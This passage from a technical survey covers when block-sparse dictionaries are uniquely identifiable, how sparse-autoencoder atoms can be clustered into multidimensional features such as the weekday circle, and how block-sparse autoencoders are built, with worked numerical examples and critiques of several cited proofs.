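The number of blocks matters when $k \geq 2$. Suppose $D$ has four blocks and $k=2$. For each of the six pairs of blocks, a larger dictionary could have two new blocks that span the same subspace as the pair. This dictionary has 12 blocks and codes every data point with two of them, but it need not contain any of the original four. Requiring the smallest dictionary excludes it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses this requirement for features with a single direction. Its theorem identifies the minimal set of features when their number is unknown, even if there are more features than dimensions.

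### From sums of blocks to single blocks

The proof first matches sets of $k$ blocks and then separates the blocks in each set.

Any $k$ blocks of $D$ span a subspace of $ks$ dimensions. The rival represents every point of this subspace using some set of $k$ rival blocks, of which there are finitely many. Finitely many smaller subspaces cannot fill a larger one, just as finitely many lines cannot fill a plane. The span of one set of rival blocks must therefore contain the whole subspace. Since that set has only $ks$ atoms, its span is exactly this subspace.

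Kong and Lucey derive this step from Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics about patterns that any large enough structure must contain. They arrange codes on a finite grid of coefficient values and colour each code by the set of blocks that the rival dictionary uses to represent the same point. A large enough grid contains two values for every coefficient such that all combinations of these values have the same colour. Two such codes that differ in one coefficient produce points that differ by a multiple of one atom, so that atom must lie in the span of the shared set of blocks.

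The paper's separate short proof for $k=1$ has a gap. Two atoms of one block are supposed to lie in the same rival block because their sum also needs a one-block code, but the rival could use a third block for the sum. Considering all points of the block, rather than only the two atoms and their sum, closes the gap.

The second step uses the fact that both dictionaries have the same number of sets of $k$ blocks, so every set of $k$ rival blocks matches a set in $D$. Suppose $k=2$ and two rival pairs share one block. The matching pairs in $D$ must also share a block, and by the first assumption their spans intersect only in the span of that block. The shared rival block therefore spans the same subspace as a block of $D$. For larger $k$, each round of intersections reduces the sets by one block until single blocks remain. The argument does not apply to the rival with 12 blocks, because only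 six of its 66 pairs need to match a pair in $D$.

### How many data points are enough?

The third assumption covers infinitely many data points, and Kong and Lucey give no finite number. Hillar and Sommer, in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give numbers for single atoms. A data point's support is the set of atoms it uses, and there are $\binom{K}{k}$ possible supports of $k$ atoms. Suppose that each support of the true dictionary has $k\binom{K}{k}$ data points in general position, meaning that any $k$ of them are linearly independent. The rival dictionary also has $\binom{K}{k}$ supports, so at least $k$ of these points must share a rival support. Those $k$ points are linearly independent, so the two supports span the same subspace. If the coefficients are random, $k+1$ points for each support suffice with probability one.

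The argument carries over to blocks. A support is then a set of $k$ blocks, and its subspace has $ks$ dimensions instead of $k$. The numbers below are for the simulated dictionary of 60 atoms in 20 blocks of three, with two active blocks, and for the same dictionary treated as 60 single atoms, six of them active:

| Data | Single atoms | Total | Blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General position | $k\binom{K}{k}^2$ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | $ks\binom{G}{k}^2$ | 216,600 |
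| Random coefficients | $(k+1)\binom{K}{k}$ | 350 million | $(ks+1)\binom{G}{k}$ | 1,330 |

Block structure lowers the requirement because it leaves only 190 supports instead of 50 million.

The simulations by Rosenblum and colleagues used 5,000 data points, which is about 26 on average for each pair of blocks, and seven per pair are enough. Without noise, the data therefore almost certainly determined all 20 blocks, at least among dictionaries of the same format. The alternating method missed 7% of the blocks because its search failed, not because it had too little data.

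A result that holds with probability one can still fail for arrangements that random points would almost never form. In *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, Cohen and Gillis (2018) construct nine data points in three dimensions that three planes can cover in two different ways, much as a 3 × 3 grid can be covered by its three rows or its three columns. Each plane contains three points, the $k+1$ required for $k=2$, yet two different dictionaries of three atoms fit the data exactly.

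A third count by Hillar and Sommer is too low. It is for data whose supports are also random, and claims that $\frac{k+1}{\beta}\binom{K}{k}$ points suffice with probability $1-\beta$. For 60 atoms with six active and $\beta=1/2$, this means an average of 14 points per support. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on the samples needed to reach each of $M$ regions at least once with probability $1-\beta$:

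$$(M-1)\,\ln\frac{M(1-\beta)}{\beta}$$

With 50 million supports as the regions, the bound is about 17.7 samples per support, so 14 are too few to give every support even one point, let alone seven. Hillar and Sommer mistakenly treat all ways of dividing the points among the supports as equally likely. Their other two counts do not depend on this assumption.

All of these counts are sufficient, but far fewer points may be enough. For dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions, Cohen and Gillis need only on the order of $K^3/(K-k)^2$ points, provided that these are well spread over the subspaces spanned by $K-1$ atoms. If a fixed share of the coefficients is zero, this number grows in proportion to $K$. They leave noise and overcomplete dictionaries to further research.

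*Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (2014) derives a lower bound on the error of any method when the data are noisy. The bound suggests that the number of data points must grow at least as $K^2$ when the number of active atoms is fixed. The paper also cites a proof that growth as $K^3N$ is enough in the overcomplete case. Both results concern sparsity in single atoms, not blocks.

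### Unequal sizes with one active block

Silva and colleagues do not require blocks of equal size, or even known sizes, but every data point may use only one block. Their theorem is about incomplete measurements. For complete data, it comes down to three conditions:

- Every block has fewer atoms than half the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent.
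- More data points use each block than it has atoms.
- The data points in a block are in general position, so any set of them no larger than the block size is linearly independent.

The proof finds the blocks by exhaustive search, starting with the smallest. It first tests every pair of data points for rank one. Two points that pass lie on the same line, which is a block of size 1. The search records these lines and removes their points. It then tests every set of three remaining points for rank two to find the planes, and continues with larger sizes. In the six-atom example with $k=1$, no two typical points lie on a line through the origin, and three points have rank two only if they come from the same plane.

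Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the search is only a device for the proof. For blocks of three and 5,000 data points, it would have to test about 2.6 × 10¹³ sets of four. It also relies on exact ranks. With any noise, almost every set of four points has full rank, so the search finds nothing without a tolerance. They write that their analysis extends to noise, but their theorem is for noiseless data. Their practical algorithm uses SAC and is guaranteed only to reach a local optimum.

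The condition on the spark is stricter than necessary because it depends on the arbitrary choice of atoms inside a block. In the six-atom example, the fifth atom is a combination of the first and third, so the spark is 3, which violates the condition for blocks of two atoms. Rotating the atoms of block 2 by 30 degrees and those of block 3 by 60 degrees, each within its own plane, raises the spark to 5. The condition then holds, although the three planes are unchanged. For $k=1$, it is enough that the atoms of any two blocks are together linearly independent.

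The search also works only if points from different blocks don't look like points from one block. Silva and colleagues take this condition from an older uniqueness result for single atoms by Aharon and colleagues. Cohen and Gillis object that such a condition nearly assumes uniqueness. Random data satisfy the condition with probability one, so the objection matters mainly for data with special patterns, such as the nine-point grid.

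### When only a maximum size is known

Kong and Lucey's second assumption fixes the block size, while SAC takes only an upper limit on it. Suppose each data point is a multiple of one of four perpendicular atoms, so the true blocks are four lines, and the user allows one active block ($k=1$) and at most two atoms per block ($s=2$). The atoms can form two pairs in three ways: [1, 1, 2, 2], [1, 2, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 2, 1]. All three partitions reconstruct every data point exactly with one active block. With 60 such atoms and a limit of three, all 9.4 × 10⁴⁷ partitions into triples would fit equally well.

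A preference for the smallest blocks keeps the four atoms in separate blocks. The search by Silva and colleagues builds in this preference by looking for lines before planes, and a penalty on block size can have a similar effect. Eksioglu's rule of never merging atoms that have no data points in common would also keep the four atoms separate.

Sometimes the ambiguity affects only some of the blocks. If the data instead come from one plane and two lines, with four atoms in total, a partition into two pairs must keep the plane's two atoms together. The other two atoms, one from each line, are paired only because they are left over.

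### When two blocks always occur together

Now let the data have eight dimensions, with four blocks that each span two consecutive coordinates. At most two blocks are active in each data point, and the first assumption of the theorem holds. But blocks 1 and 2 always occur together, so block 1 never occurs with block 3, which violates the third assumption.

The data now determine only the four-dimensional subspace that blocks 1 and 2 span together. Infinitely many ways of splitting this subspace into two planes give the same block size, error and block sparsity as the original. One split puts coordinates 1 and 3 in one plane and coordinates 2 and 4 in the other. Another uses the plane of points $(u,u)$ and the plane of points $(u,-u)$, where $u$ ranges over all pairs of numbers.

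The ambiguity disappears when blocks are active in different combinations. Data points that combine block 1 with block 3 span a second four-dimensional subspace, which intersects the first subspace in exactly the plane of block 1. With a wrong split, most of these points would need three blocks. Data points that use block 1 alone would need only two, which a limit of $k=2$ allows, so they help only a method that also minimises the number of active blocks.

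In practice, a few informative points may not be enough. If one data point in a thousand combines blocks 1 and 3, and all points have the same length, a wrong split increases the squared error by less than 0.1% of the data's energy. Noise or an imperfect search can easily hide such a small difference.

The blocks do not have to occur in every possible combination. For single atoms, Nelson and colleagues require only that, for each atom, two randomly chosen data points sometimes share that atom and no other, and that a similar condition holds for pairs of atoms, which rules out two atoms always occurring together. But they also require that the supports that occur can be told apart under both dictionaries being compared, whereas Kong and Lucey place no such condition on the rival dictionary.

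Statistical independence can also separate blocks 1 and 2. The data points in which only these two blocks are active span four dimensions. If the positions in the two planes are independent among these points, and the distribution within each plane is irreducible and not Gaussian, the uniqueness theorem for ISA implies that both planes are determined. Over the whole data set the two blocks are dependent, because they are always active or inactive together.

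### When the data fill only a few lines of a plane

Data within a block may also vary too little for block sparsity to identify the block. The seven weekdays, idealised as equally spaced points on a circle around the origin, lie on seven different lines through the origin in one plane. If the circle's size varies from one data point to the next, the data still lie only on these lines. One block of two atoms reconstructs the data exactly, and so do seven single atoms used one at a time. Both codes have a block sparsity of one. The code with single atoms uses one coefficient per data point instead of two, but needs seven atoms instead of two.

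Preferring small blocks gave the right answer for the four perpendicular atoms, but here it selects the seven lines. The search by Silva and colleagues would record seven blocks of size 1 and never reach the plane. Their theorem excludes this case because two data points from the same weekday are linearly dependent, which violates general position. Both examples consist of separate lines, and they differ only in that the four lines in four dimensions share no plane that could explain them more simply.

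Rich variation inside the block would favour the plane. Dalili and Mahdavi define a condition of local richness, under which a feature of dimension $d$ takes all directions within some small angle of a given one. They then ask how many atoms a dictionary needs if at most $k<d$ of them may be active for the feature. To reconstruct every value of length $t$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the number must be at least

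$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a full circle with one active atom, the best choice is to space the atoms evenly. An error of 10% then takes 16 atoms and an error of 1% takes 158, while two atoms suffice for zero error if both may be active. Seven weekdays need only seven atoms at any accuracy. The requirement of near-perfect reconstruction therefore separates a continuous circle from seven lines, but at an error of 23% seven atoms are enough for both.

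A method that penalises individual coefficients does not favour the plane, even when the data cover a full circle. Many sparse autoencoders penalise the sum of the absolute coefficients. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, under this penalty, adding a third atom in any other direction in the plane to two perpendicular atoms lowers the average objective, provided that the penalty is positive but not too large. This happens because points between the two atoms have a larger sum of coefficients. For example, the coefficients of (1, 1)/√2 on the two axes add up to 1.41, while an atom in its own direction needs a coefficient of only 1. Penalising each active block instead removes this advantage of adding atoms.

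If the data really consist of seven lines, more data will not add the missing variation, and block sparsity gives no reason to prefer the plane. Independence does give a reason when there are no more atoms than dimensions. The two coordinates of the weekday circle are dependent in every basis, so ISA keeps them together as one irreducible block. ISA identifies which coordinates vary independently, whereas a sparse code with seven atoms treats the weekdays as seven alternatives.

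### The theorem that is missing

Each of the results covers part of the problem:

| Result | Identifies | Block sizes | Active at once | Noise or error | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Lucey | blocks | equal, known | several | none | every possible signal |
| Silva and colleagues | blocks | unknown, may differ | one | none | finite number |
| Dalili and Mahdavi | a single block | upper limit known | one | none | unlimited |
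| Hillar and Sommer | atoms | 1 | several | none | finite number |
| Nelson and colleagues | atoms | 1 | several | small error | unlimited |

No theorem found so far covers unknown, unequal block sizes together with several active blocks in an overcomplete dictionary, even with unlimited noiseless data and unlimited computation. So none shows that a practical algorithm can find the blocks in this setting from a finite number of noisy data points.

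The recovery theorem by Dalili and Mahdavi is the closest to current practice because it concerns the training objective of a block-based autoencoder. The data come from a single feature and are spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace. The autoencoder has several blocks, each with at least as many dimensions as the feature, and activates one block per data point. A penalty discourages each block from using more dimensions than it needs. If the penalty is small enough, every global optimum uses the same block for almost all data points, and that block recovers the feature's subspace exactly. The user therefore needs only an upper limit on the feature's dimension.

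But the theorem does not show that training reaches a global optimum, and it covers only one feature, so there is no partition to find. Dalili and Mahdavi name noisy sums of several features as the next step. They also bound the number of samples for estimating the subspace, at about 530,000 for a plane in 768 dimensions with 10% error and 95% confidence. But their model has no noise, so any two samples in different directions span the plane exactly. The bound is correct but does not indicate how much data a noisy problem would need.

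The proof by Kong and Lucey intersects subspaces, so noise is a serious obstacle to it. If two four-dimensional subspaces in eight dimensions share a plane, a small random error in each will typically leave them sharing only the zero point. A robust version would have to replace exact intersections with directions in which the subspaces nearly agree, and its accuracy would depend on how clearly the blocks differ in all other directions.

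The assumption of equal block sizes may also not hold in neural networks. Fel and colleagues give all blocks of an autoencoder the same size, as Kong and Lucey's theorem requires, but their own estimates for a vision model vary, mostly between two and four dimensions per concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that a uniqueness theorem applies to a model's activations only if they satisfy its assumptions or a further result covers the violations. The overview also describes how to get more information than a fixed data set contains, using work by Liu (2026), who assumes that one can choose a system's inputs and observe its noisy outputs. If the system sums separate responses to different directions, such queries can identify the directions even when they outnumber the dimensions. This result covers only single directions, and extending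 it to blocks would require responses that depend on several directions at once.

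## Can the atoms of a trained sparse autoencoder be grouped afterwards?

Many researchers look for multidimensional features by clustering the atoms of an ordinary trained SAE, rather than learning blocks and atoms together. This approach can reuse existing SAEs, and Engels and colleagues used it to find the weekday circle. Grouping components after ICA is similar, but the separation principle behind it assumes no more atoms than dimensions, so that principle doesn't cover most SAEs, which are overcomplete. Whether clustering works therefore depends on how the SAE represents a multidimensional feature and what evidence the clustering uses to find it.

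### Clustering atoms by direction

Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by the cosine of the angle between them. They reasoned that an SAE using only two atoms to span a plane would have to activate both on most data points, which its sparsity penalty discourages. They therefore expected a large SAE to learn many atoms pointing in different directions within the plane, so that neighbouring atoms have a high cosine.

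Small tests supported this. When an SAE with ten atoms was trained on a single circle, the atoms spread around the circle and only some were active for each point. In an SAE with two atoms, both were active for every point, and a constant offset centred the result. That solution suits only a feature that is always on, because the SAE adds the offset to every reconstruction. In a second test, each data point came from one of two circles in perpendicular planes. Spectral clustering, which groups items using the main eigenvectors of their similarity matrix, assigned every atom to the correct plane. This case was easy because each point had only one active block and the correct number of clusters was given in advance.

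They then clustered the atoms of SAEs for two language models:

- For GPT-2, spectral clustering divided about 25,000 atoms into 1,000 clusters.
- For Mistral 7B, 65,536 atoms were too many for spectral clustering. The researchers linked each atom to the two atoms with the highest cosine, removed links below 0.5, and took each connected set of atoms as a cluster. One layer gave about 2,700 clusters.

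For each cluster, they reconstructed the activations from its atoms alone and dropped the data points where none of these atoms was active. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most. They found circles for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, while the first measured how strongly the feature was present. The whole shape is therefore closer to a cone and needs at least three dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also shows that the circle of months undulates in a third direction.

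The weekday cluster appears across a fairly wide range of thresholds, but a threshold that is too low joins all atoms into one cluster, and one that is too high isolates each atom.

Engels and colleagues also argue that the subspaces of different clusters are nearly perpendicular by construction, because atoms in different clusters have a cosine below the threshold. This does not follow, because a cosine below the threshold can be strongly negative. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1, so they can end up in different clusters even though they span the same line.

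### Two tests of whether a cluster is reducible

A cluster of similar atoms may still combine unrelated features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in one of two ways:

- The feature is separable if $a$ and $b$ are independent. Latitude and longitude could be an example.
- The feature is a mixture if $b$ is constant on some of the data points, so that these points lie in a space of lower dimension. An example is a code with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

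Separability resembles Theis's criterion for ISA, except that Theis allows any invertible linear map and uses all data points. Separability is measured only on the points where the feature is active, which removes dependence that arises only because two coordinates switch on and off together.

Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature $f$ comes to each:

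$$S(f)=\min I(a;b),\qquad M_\varepsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\ P\left(|v\cdot f+c|<\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(v\cdot f+c)^2\right]}\right)$$

The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information over all rotations. The mixture index $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of data points that fit into a narrow band around a line, or around a hyperplane in higher dimensions. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$. Both scores are computed on projections of each cluster onto pairs of principal components, then averaged. For $S$, mutual information is estimated on a 40 × 40 grid at each of 1,000 angles. These estimates are too high when cells contain few points, so a rarely used cluster can look less separable than it is.

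The weekday circle shows why these measures give a degree of reducibility rather than a yes or no. For a continuous circle and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best band lies just inside the edge and contains 22% of the points. For seven equally spaced points, a line through any two contains 2/7, or 29%, of them. The seven points are therefore a mixture by the exact definition but irreducible by Theis's. This fits the later finding by Gupta and colleagues that the weekdays behave like seven separate states.

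Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by $S(1-M_\varepsilon)$. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Months fell to 105th when the two scores were combined another way. The tests therefore help decide which clusters to inspect first, but a high score does not establish that a cluster is a meaningful feature. The researchers inspected about 500 GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 Mistral clusters by eye, but could not say whether there are few such features, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering had missed them.

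### Changing the weekday inside the model

The tests use only statistics, so Engels and colleagues also checked whether the circles affect a model's answers. They asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday or which month is four months from January:

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
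| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles, but its answers are almost random, so a circle in the activations does not mean the model can calculate with it.

In the two larger models, the researchers moved the starting day's position on the circle to that of another day. They set everything outside the plane to its average over all questions, so that information about the day stored there could not influence the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation.

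These interventions mostly used a plane fitted to labelled prompts. The researchers also tested the SAE plane, which clustering had found without labels. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so more negative values mean a more successful intervention. In layer 8 of Mistral, the fitted plane gave −2.58 and the SAE plane gave −2.01. When they applied both planes to layer 6, the fitted plane had almost no effect (0.03), while the SAE plane still gave −2.32. Clustering had therefore found directions that affect the model's answer across several layers.

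The experiment shows that the plane encodes the starting day, but not that the model adds days by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues found that a related Llama model does not add months this way.

### Eight atoms on a circle

Suppose an SAE represents a plane with eight atoms spaced 45 degrees apart and activates only the atom closest to each data point. For points spread evenly around a circle, this leaves just 5% of the energy unexplained. No two atoms are active together, so the statistic that SAC uses is zero for every pair.

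Suppose the data also contain a second, independent plane with eight atoms of its own. SAC then starts by merging atoms from different planes, because these sometimes share data points and atoms from the same plane never do.

Direction is more informative here. Neighbouring atoms have a cosine of 0.71, perpendicular ones 0 and opposite ones −1. The result then depends on the linkage rule. If the atoms first form four neighbouring pairs, the remaining merges happen at these similarities:

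| Linkage rule | Atoms to pairs | Pairs to fours | Fours to all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average cosine | 0.71 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Lowest cosine | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first rule finds the whole plane and the other two stop at four pairs. The method for Mistral is equivalent to the first rule in this example. It connects each atom to its two neighbours, which closes the ring.

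The same method would miss a plane with fewer atoms. Evenly spaced atoms have a cosine of at least 0.5 with their neighbours only if there are six or more. Two perpendicular atoms, the most compact representation, have a cosine of zero, so the method would not group them. Clustering by direction therefore works better the more finely the SAE has split the feature.

Lowering the threshold would help with small groups but would also join unrelated atoms through chains of intermediate ones. A more direct sign of a plane is that any three of its atoms are linearly dependent. Comparing pairs cannot detect this, and testing every triple is impractical because 25,000 atoms form 2.6 trillion triples.

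### Known manifolds and three ways to represent them

Bhalla and colleagues tested how SAEs represent manifolds, which here are curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices that lie in a subspace. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape and placed these 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of points from four manifolds, with almost no noise. Each SAE had 512 atoms and used a fixed number of them per data point, and this number ranged from 3 to 25 across SAEs.

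The number of active atoms changed how the SAE represented a manifold:

- With few active atoms, the SAE broke each manifold into pieces and also used the same atoms for other manifolds. The researchers call this shattering.
- At an intermediate number, a small group of atoms spanned the manifold's subspace, which they call capture.
- With many active atoms, several redundant atoms covered each part of the manifold, and individual atoms became less specific. They call this dilution.

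To measure capture, they selected about as many atoms as the manifold's subspace has dimensions and checked how much of the manifold those atoms could reconstruct from the actual codes. The score was highest with about four active atoms. Four atoms cannot fully capture most of the shapes, because they span at most four dimensions and the four manifolds in a data point span 10.5 on average.

The benchmark is also easier than it looks, because although the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, the subspaces of all 48 manifolds add up to at most 126 dimensions, which fit into the 128 available. The true subspaces therefore do not have to share dimensions, whereas in the overcomplete case they would.

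### Grouping by conditional dependence

Co-activation is ambiguous as evidence. Two atoms may be active together because they span one subspace or because their topics often occur in the same text. Bhalla and colleagues try to separate the two with an Ising model, a probability model for many on-off variables. Let $s_i$ be 1 if atom $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The model is

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

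The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each atom is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how atoms $i$ and $j$ depend on each other given the states of all other atoms. It is positive if the two tend to be active together, negative if they exclude each other, and zero if they are independent given those states.

The method fits the couplings between atoms to the codes, then groups atoms with strong positive or negative couplings, using a standard algorithm for finding communities in a network. The eight atoms on a circle exclude each other, so their negative couplings could place them in one group. The method then uses PCA to check whether each group's codes have a low-dimensional structure.

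However, detecting exclusion takes a lot of data. Suppose the plane is active on 10% of data points, so each atom is active on 1.25%. Two unrelated atoms of this frequency would share one data point in 6,400, so seeing no shared points in a sample of 1,000 is no evidence of exclusion. The sample would need about 19,000 points for the expected number of shared points to reach three, and a hundred times as many for atoms ten times rarer. Exclusion is also common between unrelated features, since an atom for French poetry and one for Python code may never be active on the same token. And because all pairs of the eight atoms exclude each other equally, the order around the circle can be recovered only from their directions, not from their couplings.

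Another problem is that the data in the synthetic test cannot alone determine the couplings' signs, which the researchers use to distinguish capture from shattering. Every code in that test has the same number of active atoms, so the sum of all $s_i$ is constant, and adding the same number to every coupling leaves all probabilities unchanged. The signs therefore depend partly on the penalty in the fitting procedure.

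Even so, the groups matched the true manifolds well. The coupling matrix had clear blocks with about 8 to 16 active atoms, and reconstructions from the recovered groups resembled all eight kinds of shape. Bhalla and colleagues show this in plots and give no recovery rate, so we cannot compare their result with the 93% that Rosenblum and colleagues report for the alternating method.

### The same comparison in a language model

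Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and examined known shapes such as temperatures, colours and years. None achieved compact capture, because reconstructing a shape took many more atoms than its subspace has dimensions. The researchers interpret this as dilution. For years, some atoms responded to the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

They then compared five measures of similarity between atoms, using the three most relevant atoms for each of three shapes (colours, weekdays and temperature). Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one atom is active given that another is) separated the shapes most clearly, while cosine similarity and the correlation of activation strengths did not. The test covered only nine atoms, and conditional co-activation did about as well as the Ising model, so the results give little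 reason to prefer the more complex method.

In an unsupervised search of 32,768 atoms, which have 537 million possible couplings, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a previously unknown group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers say that atoms can be grouped after training, but not reliably, because many atoms respond to more than one thing.

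The poor result for cosine seems to contradict Engels and colleagues, who found weekdays that way. The measures respond to different representations of the same plane:

| How the SAE represents the plane | Cosine | Co-activation | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular atoms, active together | 0 | high | positive |
| Eight atoms, active one at a time | 0.71 between neighbours | 0 | negative |
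| Many atoms, active a few at a time | high between neighbours | positive between neighbours | mixed |

No measure in the table gives the same signal in all three cases. Engels and colleagues suggest taking the higher of the cosine and the Jaccard similarity for each pair of atoms (the Jaccard similarity is the number of data points that use both atoms divided by the number that use at least one). This would cover the first two rows, but it would also include the false links from both measures.

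### What co-occurrence clusters contain

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom clustered atoms of SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2b by Jaccard similarity, computed over individual tokens. They removed weak links until the largest cluster had at most 200 atoms. One cluster had eight atoms for weekdays, and PCA of their codes again gave a ring with the days in calendar order.

Seven of these atoms each responded to one weekday, which is close to the example with eight atoms that exclude each other. The eighth marked weekday tokens without a space in front of them, although on its own it seemed to be a second atom for Tuesday. Grouping by co-occurrence worked here because this eighth atom, which encodes something other than the day, was active alongside each of the other seven.

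Without such a link, a cluster for number words covered "two" to "ten" but not "one". The SAE had an atom for "one", and its direction was the closest of all to a general direction for number words, but it rarely occurred with the others. Clarke and colleagues also found that clusters become smaller and rarer as SAEs get wider. This is consistent with wider SAEs splitting features into more atoms that exclude each other, so the method may work worst on the largest SAEs.

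Atoms that exclude each other on a single token can still co-occur over a longer stretch of text, because a document that mentions Monday often mentions Tuesday too. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) counted two atoms as co-occurring if both were active within the same 256 tokens. It compared five measures of co-occurrence on 50,000 documents and clustered about 16,000 atoms of a Gemma-2-2b SAE. The agreement between these clusters and clusters based on direction exceeded chance by 954 standard deviations. This shows that the agreement is real, but it doesn't measure how close the agreement is. With two clusters, the method separated code and mathematics from English text. These are topics, and there is no reason to expect a topic to form one low-dimensional subspace.

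Two other studies chose different statistics:

- *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the mutual information between the on-off states of two atoms and divides it by the geometric mean of their entropies. It keeps the top 1% of pairs and finds 814 clusters of at least four atoms.
- *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) links atoms whose on-off states have a correlation above 0.35. This gives four clusters of 27 to 64 atoms, which correspond to the intended route and the speed of the car. A second clustering method put 94.3% of the atoms in the same groups.

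Both measures would probably miss the eight atoms. Mutual information does reflect exclusion, but for two atoms that are each active 1.25% of the time and never together, its normalised value is only 0.002, compared with 1 for two atoms that are always active together. Their correlation is −0.013. In the driving study, two clustering methods agreed, which shows that the groups are stable for that measure, but another measure could give different groups.

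Atoms can also co-occur because they form a hierarchy. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looks for families in which a general parent atom occurs with several specific child atoms that rarely occur with each other. The weekday cluster has the same pattern of links, so the pattern alone is not enough to distinguish a general category with separate members from a plane that the SAE has divided into sectors.

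The codes contain more information when neighbouring atoms are active together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) applies PCA to the coefficients of twelve atoms for months, without using the atoms' directions, and the points still form a low-dimensional shape. If exactly one of the twelve were active each time, with equal frequency and strength, all months would be equally far apart and the coefficients would show no order.

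Atoms could also be grouped by their effects on the model's output. In an example from *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), the atoms with effects similar to a wedding atom's included ones for ceremonies, invitations and the bride and groom, while the atoms with similar directions included ones for parents and siblings. The researchers selected the members of these groups by hand, so this is an illustration rather than a test.

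### What grouping cannot repair

Clustering assigns atoms to groups but does not change the atoms or recompute the codes. If the SAE has learned only one direction of a plane, grouping cannot add the other, and the missing part remains in the reconstruction error.

A mixed atom is harder to notice. Suppose one true block spans the first two axes and another spans the third and fourth, but the SAE has learned the atom (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2 instead of separate atoms for the second and third axes. A partition must put this atom in one block. If it joins (1, 0, 0, 0), the two atoms span a plane at a distance of 0.5 from the first true block, whereas Rosenblum and colleagues required a distance below 0.01. Putting the atom in the other block causes the same error there.

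Such mixing may be hard to avoid. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) describes a conflict between reconstructing accurately with few active atoms and having each atom represent only one feature. Atoms that achieve low error with sparse codes are therefore not necessarily safe to group. *Broken Latents* reports that in toy models with fewer atoms than true features, even SAEs whose encoder and decoder share weights suffer from absorption, in which a specific atom takes over part of a general atom's role and the general one stays inactive. Absorption removes co-activations that a clustering method would need, and Clarke and colleagues suspect that it explains the missing "one".

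Dilution leads to incomplete groups. Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 atoms that respond to the names of months in an SAE for Mistral 7B. The twelve that contribute most account for only 28% of these atoms' total activation on month names. A group of twelve atoms, one for each month, might therefore look complete but leave out most of the activation. Some atoms may also belong to several groups, but a partition puts each atom in only one. For example, an atom for the last digit of a number may serve both years and prices.

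The SAE can also change the shape that the second stage examines. In the eight-atom example, reconstructing each point of a continuous circle from a single atom places all the points on eight rays. A line through two opposite rays contains a quarter of the points, so the exact definition classifies the reconstruction as a mixture, though the original circle is not. To tell whether the gaps between rays come from the model or the SAE, one has to project the original activations onto the group's plane, as Engels and colleagues did for weekdays.

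Finally, a group that is clear in the statistics may not be separately changeable. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that each atom corresponded to at most one concept and each concept was spread over many atoms, yet changing a single atom usually affected several concepts. It is therefore necessary to test each group by intervening on all of it. If the test fails because the atoms are wrong, they need to be refitted, for example by running BK-SVD on the groups and then coding the data again.

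## What do autoencoders built from blocks learn?

Recent autoencoders fix the partition before training, so they don't need to search over partitions. With blocks of three, atoms 1 to 3 form the first block, atoms 4 to 6 the second, and so on. Which initial atoms are grouped together doesn't matter, because they start out random and any other division into triples gives the same model with its atoms renumbered. Gradient descent then determines which subspace each block spans.

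The atoms of a block therefore belong together by construction, whereas clustering after training has to infer the groups. But a block may not correspond to a single feature. One feature may occupy several blocks, because it has more dimensions than a block or because different blocks cover different parts of it. A block with spare dimensions may also hold several features. Training can also fail. BK-SVD with a fixed partition recovered few blocks in simulations by Rosenblum and colleagues, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found that features tend to stay in the block where they first settle.

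### Three block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues call their models block-sparse featurizers (BSFs). A BSF has $G$ blocks of $s$ atoms. Its encoder computes raw coefficients $u_j$ for every block, a selection rule turns them into final coefficients $z_j$, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the contributions:

$$\hat x=\sum_{j=1}^{G}D_j\,z_j$$

The main selection rule keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms:

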